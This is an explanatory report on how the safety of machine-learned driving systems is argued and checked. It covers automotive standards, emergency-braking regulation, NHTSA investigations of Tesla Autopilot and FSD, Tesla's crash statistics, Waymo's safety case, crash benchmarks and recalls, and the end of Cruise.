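The standard requires makers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a limitation of the system into a danger. Low sun is one example, because glare can hide a stationary lorry from a camera. For each known condition, the maker improves the system, restricts its use or shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. The maker must also search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of, through road tests, simulation and reports from cars in use. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, so a maker who expects drivers to stop watching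 has to deal with it. The standard sets no required number of test kilometres, so each maker has to justify its own target.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to machine-learned parts. A maker starts with a safety requirement for the vehicle and derives what the network must achieve, such as how far away it must detect a child and how often it may fail. The maker then specifies what the training and test data must contain, checks the data for gaps and wrong labels, tests the network on separate data, and monitors it after release. An assurance argument links this evidence to the original requirement.

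This is a form of learning assurance and fills part of the gap that Borg and colleagues found. It gives an assessor a record to inspect but does not set a universal error rate for pedestrian detectors.

### Missed braking and false braking

Emergency braking has the easier safety argument of the two products, because the driver is still driving. If the system misses an obstacle, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, unless they have come to rely on it. The new danger is braking when there is no obstacle, which can cause a rear-end collision.

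The false-alarm rate per image has to be extremely low because the camera produces so many images. A camera that delivers 20 images a second for 300 hours a year produces about 22 million. If the system braked in response to a single image, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would cause about 22 needless emergency stops a year. Developers therefore make the system wait until several images show the obstacle or the radar confirms it. Waiting delays braking, and requiring confirmation causes the system to miss some real obstacles.

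The choice gets harder as speed increases. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 8 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, so it must start braking at least 0.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. From 100 kilometres an hour, it needs 48 metres and must start at least 1.7 seconds before impact. A driver can swerve around an obstacle in about a second at either speed, so at the higher speed the system has to brake while the driver may still intend to steer past.

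UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, concentrates on lower speeds. A car must avoid hitting a stationary car from speeds up to about 40 kilometres an hour. From 60, a collision is allowed, but at no more than 35. The regulation has a similar test with a pedestrian crossing the road in daylight. A system can be approved even if it fails up to 10% of the test runs with car and pedestrian targets. Makers must also show that the system avoids braking when a driver would see no danger.

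The US rule, FMVSS 127, is stricter. Cars must avoid a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour (100 kilometres an hour) and detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The brakes must also engage when a crash is imminent, at speeds up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

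FMVSS 127 isn't yet in force for carmakers. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and gave most of them until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed extending the deadline to September 2031, but the 2029 deadline stands until the change is final, according to Jacob's *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (2026). In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, CollisionWeek reports in *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

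Carmakers want changes to the rule as well as more time. Their trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that the 62-mile-an-hour requirement is unrealistic and would make cars brake erratically. The rule already tests for false braking, but only in a few situations, such as driving over a steel plate or between two parked cars. NHTSA is inviting evidence that unexpected braking is a serious risk, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

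Lorry drivers have already complained of such braking. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* describes systems that reacted to the shadow of a bridge or to a guardrail on a bend. NHTSA has 18 complaints about certain Freightliner lorries, some of which stopped completely in a travel lane.

### The effect of emergency braking on crashes

Crash records provide better evidence for emergency braking than any analysis of its networks. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared cars with the system to cars of the same models without it. In 2017 she reported that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often. A warning alone reduced these crashes by 27%.

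The cars were otherwise alike, so their weight or brakes cannot explain the difference. Buyers who chose the system may have been more careful drivers, but they would have had to be far more careful to account for a halving.

The effect on pedestrian crashes is smaller. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found about 27% fewer such crashes among cars whose systems could detect pedestrians, but no measurable benefit on dark roads without street lights. An average over all conditions would not have shown this weakness, which explains why the darkness tests in FMVSS 127 matter and why carmakers find them difficult.

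These studies measure the whole product, including the driver's response to the warning, so they cannot show how often the network fails to detect someone. That rate isn't necessary for this use, because the claim is only that cars with the system have fewer crashes than cars without it.

### Whether Autopilot's drivers were watching

The safety argument for continuous assistance cannot rest on the same claim, because the driver has handed part of the driving to the system. If Autopilot fails to detect a stationary lorry and the driver is not watching, neither the system nor the driver brakes.

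NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the largest test of the supervision argument so far. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

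For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, which is normally enough distance to stop. In 82% of 135 crashes with usable braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had still passed Tesla's checks on their attention.

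In the other 256 crashes, the car left the road. In 145 of these, it lost its grip, for example on a wet surface. In the remaining 111, the driver appeared to have unknowingly switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, while cruise control kept the car moving. A driver who believes the car is still steering cannot supervise it properly, even if they are looking ahead.

Investigators examined only crashes, so they did not count the times an attentive driver corrected Autopilot and no crash followed. Their figures show that supervision failed in many crashes where the driver had plenty of warning, but not how often it fails per million kilometres.

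NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar products from other makers and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to turn on and did much of the driving, but checked the driver's attention only weakly. It also resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver persisted. Competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed on their own, which kept the driver involved. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that the mismatch between how much Autopilot did and how weakly it checked attention had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". A maker applying ISO 21448 would have had to address that misuse in the design.

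### The 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and sent out new software with more effective warnings and changes to reduce confusion about which functions were on. By July 2025, 98.6% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

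In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked, after at least 20 crashes of cars with the updated software. The agency had tested the update with the driver-facing camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. The camera test is stronger evidence against the remedy than the crashes are, because 20 crashes among 2 million cars do not establish a crash rate.

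Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with.

### What happens to attention

Even a better warning system might not have been enough, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. By the end, drivers whose cars kept themselves in the lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

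In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues tested whether reminders and instructions would solve the problem. Drivers supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in the lane, and the test car did not react. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Many had evidently expected the car to avoid it.

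Only 72% of the drivers avoided the collision, which would put this hazard in the worst controllability class of ISO 26262, for hazards that fewer than 90% of drivers can avoid. The experiment staged one surprising event on a closed track, and drivers on a real road might be quicker to distrust the car. But the result exposes a weakness in any remedy that only checks where the driver is looking, because a camera can't establish that a driver who is watching the road is ready to brake.

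Improving the network makes it harder for drivers to supervise. Drivers learn to expect mistakes from a network that makes a dangerous one every day, but if it makes only one a year, they mostly learn that they don't need to intervene. Crashes will still decrease if mistakes decline faster than drivers get worse at catching them, but nobody can assume that in advance.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

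FSD gives its driver more to supervise than Autopilot does. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic while FSD was engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured. Several of the incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error. Tesla has since taken action to correct the problem there.

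Some of the cars stopped at the red light and then drove off before it changed. The driver may have no sign of such an error until the car moves, and some owners complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA is therefore examining whether even an attentive driver would have had time to intervene.

Another investigation concerns poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Software is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or similar conditions impaired the cameras and the car warned the driver only just before impact or not at all. In each crash, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the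 nine.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), a letter to Tesla, adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities. Glare and fog also make it harder for people to see, so the network and its supervisor can fail for the same reason. Radar would have been less affected, and NHTSA asks Tesla in the letter for material on an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

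The change to cameras may also have increased false braking. Tesla and NHTSA received reports of unexpected slowing in about 25,900 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, often on sunny roads with shadows. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) says that some of this behaviour coincided with the move away from radar. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within three seconds, and drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, after software updates and a steep fall in complaints. Supervision seems to have worked here because the error was obvious and easy for the driver to correct.

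Teslas have continued to be involved in fatal crashes with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which the Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three others, found in federal records in November. The reports do not establish that the software caused these crashes. Outsiders cannot judge whether it caused the first two, because Tesla had the explanations for the stationary cars redacted.

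### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla defends the safety of its driver assistance by comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it, and an American average of one per 670,000 miles. By these figures, a car on Autopilot crashes less than a tenth as often per mile as the average car.

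Tesla's crash counts are not comparable with the national average. NHTSA says Tesla mostly learns of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag. If the national average covers all police-reported crashes, the rate for airbag crashes alone would be about one per 3.7 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from more than tenfold to less than twofold. The same correction would put the crash rate of Teslas without Autopilot at almost three times the average, which is hard to believe, so the definitions probably differ in other ways too.

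Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot removes some of these differences, but not the difference in roads. Suppose drivers crash once per 2 million miles on motorways and once per 500,000 miles elsewhere. A system that had no effect would appear four times safer than manual driving if people used it for all their motorway miles and nowhere else. Drivers also tend to take over in difficult conditions, so some of the riskiest miles are counted as manual driving. However, Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, so a last-moment handover doesn't shift the crash to manual driving.

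Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla does not receive data from every severe crash, because the car may have no mobile signal or the impact may destroy its antenna. In August 2025 NHTSA also began examining why Tesla had submitted some crash reports several months late, although the rules generally required them within one to five days, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

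In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. These figures would let the agency calculate crash rates for FSD and for manual driving in the same models. A fair comparison would also need the type of road, the weather and the severity of each crash, recorded in the same way whether or not FSD was on.

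## Driverless taxis: comparison with human crash rates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Because no driver can correct the software, Waymo has to show that the car drives well enough by itself. Its main public evidence is that its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

Waymo reports on its safety hub, a regularly updated web page of crash data, that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) reported that the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. The taxis are Level 4 on the SAE scale, which means that the system does all the driving within its operational design domain and has to reach a safe stop on its own if it cannot continue.

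### The networks and what surrounds them

Waymo's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks use the readings to find other road users, predict where each will go and help plan the car's path. The three kinds of sensor fail in different conditions, so glare is less likely to hide an object from a Waymo car than from a Tesla that relies on cameras alone. But extra sensors do not help when the software misinterprets what they detect. For example, every sensor may clearly detect a row of traffic cones, but the software still has to work out that the lane beyond them is closed.

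Waymo maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there. The map records lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, so the car can compare what it detects with what should be there. Road works make the map wrong until someone updates it.

Other software checks a planned path before the car follows it, much as a run-time monitor would, and can reject one that passes too close to a cyclist. If this software relies on the same networks to detect cyclists, though, it cannot correct for a cyclist they have missed. When the car cannot continue, it falls back on a safe stop, which Waymo (2020) calls a "minimal risk condition". A stop that is safe in a side street may be dangerous on a motorway, so the fallback needs its own safety evidence.

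People can also help remotely. Waymo's fleet response team can confirm what the car has detected and give it more information, but does not steer or brake, according to an outline of the company's safety framework (Waymo, 2020). The team advises the software, which controls the car, whereas in industrial plants software commonly advises people. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and a remote worker can give it a wrong answer. Waymo says an outside auditor found its remote assistance consistent with industry best practice.

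### The claim of no unreasonable risk

The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the car industry's standards define safety. ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Someone therefore has to decide how much risk society accepts, and so far Waymo has mostly made that decision itself.

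Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explain how Waymo, their employer, divides the claim into parts. They sort hazards into three groups:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the car and its equipment, for example a blind spot left by the placement of the sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, for example passing too close to a pedestrian.
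- In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, for example an intruder getting into the car.

For each group, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, conditions that must hold before it will accept the remaining risk. To look for gaps in the behavioural criteria, Favarò and colleagues ask five questions about each one. They ask how bad the outcome could be and whether the Waymo car started the conflict or responded to someone else's mistake. They also ask whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic law, staying out of conflicts or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, whether the car is working normally or with a fault, and whether the criterion applies to single events or averages.

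One of Waymo's tests measures how well a car in normal working order avoids a collision when another road user does something surprising. The safety case is incomplete unless other tests cover conflicts that the Waymo car itself creates and driving with a failed sensor.

Favarò and colleagues also recommend looking at both averages and single events. A car with a good average may still make the same dangerous mistake every time a particular situation arises. Reviewing events only one at a time can miss a slow rise in minor crashes that each look excusable.

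A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them tend to collect evidence in their favour. Waymo had a team separate from the people who run the tests write its case, and another reviewer checked it for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. The 2023 paper describes the method but does not include the safety case itself, so readers can judge whether the structure is sensible but not whether the evidence is good.

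### What UL 4600 asks for

Favarò and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products. The American safety organisation UL first published the standard in 2020, and Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who criticised Tesla's Autopilot recall, led the drafting.

UL 4600 requires a developer to write a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, including the data used for machine learning, sensor faults, pedestrian behaviour, maintenance and misuse. A developer who thinks a topic does not apply must explain why. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the case against the standard.

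Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken on the road that would show if a claim in the safety case was false. For a claim that the car keeps a safe distance from cyclists, the developer might count how often it comes within a metre of one. A rise in that number would give the developer reason to doubt the claim before a cyclist was hurt.

The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test distance, so two companies could both meet it while accepting different levels of risk. It is useful because it requires a company to write down its safety argument and let someone else check it for gaps. Regulators have begun to ask for this too. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* describes state rules that require companies running driverless lorries to submit safety cases and complete up to 500,000 miles of testing.

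### How Waymo approves a new software version

Waymo releases new software repeatedly, and each version could introduce errors that the last one did not have. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
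| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software compares with a model driver when others cause the danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
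| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or slows without good reason |
| Rules of the road | Scores in traffic-law scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
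| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Every remaining risk above "very low", with a deadline for dealing with it |
| Field safety | Problems on the road that may require a partial or complete suspension of service |

Waymo still uses conventional verification where it can write testable requirements, as its verification criterion shows. Its collision avoidance tests compare the system with a model of a sober, attentive driver. This is a stricter benchmark than average human driving, which includes driving while impaired or distracted.

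Approval goes through three levels of staff. Each of the twelve methods has an owner, who recommends a target before the evaluation starts and later reports how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision on the targets and the release.

The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog, cap the total mileage, give more of that mileage to cities where the evidence is stronger, and install the software on a few cars first. These limits expose fewer people to an error that testing missed and give Waymo time to compare the cars' behaviour with its predictions.

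Missing the target for one criterion does not automatically block a release, although a single event has sometimes been enough to stop one. The board weighs the results together because Favarò and colleagues do not think anyone can yet combine such different risks into one number. They are probably right, but this leaves a lot to the board's judgement. The paper omits Waymo's targets, so an outsider cannot tell how demanding the review is. The researchers want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks later.

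Waymo (2025) says this is more detail than any other autonomous vehicle company has made public. Outsiders can still check the crash record more thoroughly than any other part of the argument. Waymo, however, uses the safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, and uses the crash record only to test that decision afterwards.

### The crash record to June 2026

The safety hub gives crash rates for Waymo's cars and for human drivers, along with the number of crashes avoided. The approximate crash counts below are calculated from those figures.

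| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Waymo per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

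The estimated 95% reduction is imprecise because there were only three serious crashes. That count would be plausible if the true average were anywhere from about 0.6 to 9, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large benefit.

Waymo's reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers has held steady as its mileage has grown. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles, and the figure at 220 million was 94%. The number of serious crashes works out at three in both cases. Human drivers would be expected to have about eight serious crashes in the 51 million miles between the two totals, and Waymo recorded none.

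Some recent crashes may be missing from that count. When Waymo's initial report to NHTSA describes a crash as serious or fatal, the company requests the police report, and it classes the crash as "unknown" if the police report does not arrive before publication. If three more crashes were confirmed as serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%. Injuries that seemed moderate at first but turned out to be serious might also be missing.

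### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Crash rates vary so much from place to place that comparing driverless taxis with the national crash rate per mile would be misleading. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and adjusts for where in each county the taxis drive. For example, if human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the city centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, they average 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 5.2, the average for humans driving the same mix of streets.

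Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Comparing it with the rate for crashes would make a fleet that drives exactly like the public look almost twice as dangerous.

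NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, so its rate would still be well below the benchmark. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

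Police records do not count vehicles that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact. This keeps the human and Waymo counts consistent, but it also leaves out a crash in which a taxi brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide with each other.

Crashes are more common late at night, but the comparison does not adjust for time of day because Waymo lacks the human mileage data to do so. Human crash records also cover driving in storms, when a taxi company can suspend its service. The current cities get little snow, so the results are not evidence that the taxis would perform as well in a northern winter.

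### Results by type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The study was written for Waymo and passed peer review at a road-safety journal. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Serious-injury crashes were also significantly less frequent overall, and no type of crash was significantly more frequent.

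The latest data from the hub show a similar pattern for injury crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
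| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The table does not separate crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit. A large share of rear-end crashes would be expected if the car rarely hits anything but cannot stop others from hitting it, although a car that stops unexpectedly can contribute to being hit.

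The evidence is still unclear for two types of crash with an airbag deployment. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes, where about 13 would be expected, and 19 secondary crashes, compared with about 30 expected. Neither difference is statistically significant.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has limited freedom to choose which crashes it counts, because NHTSA requires every operator to report crashes in which anyone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, and can investigate if reports are missing. Waymo bases its counts on those reports and publishes the files that other researchers need to repeat the calculation. However, Waymo is the only source of the mileage, does the analysis and benefits from the result.

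Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said that the consistency of the results across cities supports Waymo's conclusions. She also credited Waymo with taking seriously the differences between human and taxi data. Her comments appear in Waymo's own announcement and are expert opinion rather than a replication of the results.

Insurance claims come from a different source, so they provide a partial check. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models, so newer safety equipment accounts for little of the difference. The study was still under peer review when Waymo described it on the hub.

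The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That doesn't settle whether the benchmark is strict enough, because society does not normally accept a professional driver for being better than an average that includes drunk drivers. Even if careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had 29 over the same distance, and Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer. Under the same assumption, the reduction in airbag crashes would shrink to about 63%.

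Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, between passengers or on the way to a charger. Waymo accepts that this lowers its injury rate somewhat without any improvement in driving, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and the rates of airbag crashes and injury crashes were both 82% lower than for human drivers. Empty cars also cannot explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians.

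Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. Waymo includes them in the serious-injury category but does not compare them separately, because fatal crashes are so rare per mile of human driving that its own mileage is still too small. Instead, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are weaker evidence than real driving because they depend on how realistically the simulation reproduces the sensors and the other road users.

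Waymo also argues that its taxis would increase the total number of crashes only if they raised total mileage by more than 80%, but that threshold is wrong in general because the effect depends on which journeys the taxis replace. At these rates, a taxi that replaces a human-driven car should prevent crashes, but one that replaces a bus ride or makes a journey nobody would otherwise have made adds to the total.

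The largest gap in the comparison is the lack of data at freeway speeds. The hub covers only surface streets, because Waymo did not yet have enough freeway miles to analyse. A safety record at city speeds cannot show that the same software is safe on freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most serious problems.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars could stop for such a bus and then drive on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still extended. Waymo had already updated its whole fleet when it filed the recall in December 2025.

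The update may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, which covered nearly 3,000 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents occurred after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, had opened its own investigation earlier that year.

Crash rates barely reflect this error. Suppose that Waymo's cars illegally passed a school bus once every million miles, and that one pass in 1,000 seriously injured a child. Over 271 million miles, that would add about 0.3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers, but few people would call the behaviour acceptable. Waymo has its own criteria on traffic law and single events to catch such cases, but in applying them here it either missed the error or judged the first correction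 too favourably.

NHTSA and the safety board are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

### Floods and closed freeways

In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). One had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo had no permanent fix ready, so it restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps, according to an NHTSA letter. Narrowing the operational design domain was quicker than correcting the software, and restricting a human driver with the same weakness would have been harder.

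Road works have been a more persistent problem. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fail to recognise the construction zone, or both.

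People also drive into closed lanes, but seven drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day for the same reason. Cars that run identical software tend to repeat an error wherever the same situation arises. An average crash rate treats crashes as independent, so it understates how quickly one error could cause many crashes in a large fleet.

As part of its monitoring, Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving, according to the recall text quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to a summary titled *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

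The problem came back within months. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get round a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

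Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no remedy. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction. Waymo had finished the software fix for that problem on 6 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, so those incidents would not have worsened its record in the crash comparison.

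### The end of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main American competitor until a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres while she was trapped underneath.

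Earlier that year, Cruise had published a favourable comparison with human drivers over its first million driverless miles. The comparison could not have shown this danger, because it counted collisions but did not cover what the car did after one. An attentive human driver would probably have suspected that someone was under the car and not moved it.

California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of initially failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere. According to a paper for the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. General Motors ended its funding of the taxi service in December 2024.

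Cruise's disclosure of the crash did as much damage as the crash itself, because regulators rely on companies for video, mileage and the first account of what happened. Once regulators doubted Cruise's account of this crash, they had little reason to trust its statistics about others.

### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's taxi service, which is newer and smaller than Waymo's, began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026, Tesla began to offer some rides without an employee on board. The service's early miles are not evidence of driverless safety, because the employee may have prevented crashes.

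There is also much less public evidence for Tesla. It has to report crashes to NHTSA under the same order as Waymo, but it has had the descriptions withheld as confidential, so readers often cannot tell whether the Tesla hit something or was hit. Tesla does not appear to publish anything equivalent to Waymo's hub, which gives driverless miles by city, crash identifiers and a benchmark for the same streets. Its best-known safety figures are for cars with a supervising driver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) said that Tesla had tried to keep even basic data from the public.

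This means that outsiders cannot calculate the crash rate of Tesla's taxis, but it does not show that they are more dangerous than Waymo's. Outsiders also cannot infer the rate from Waymo's results, because Tesla's cars use different software and sensors.

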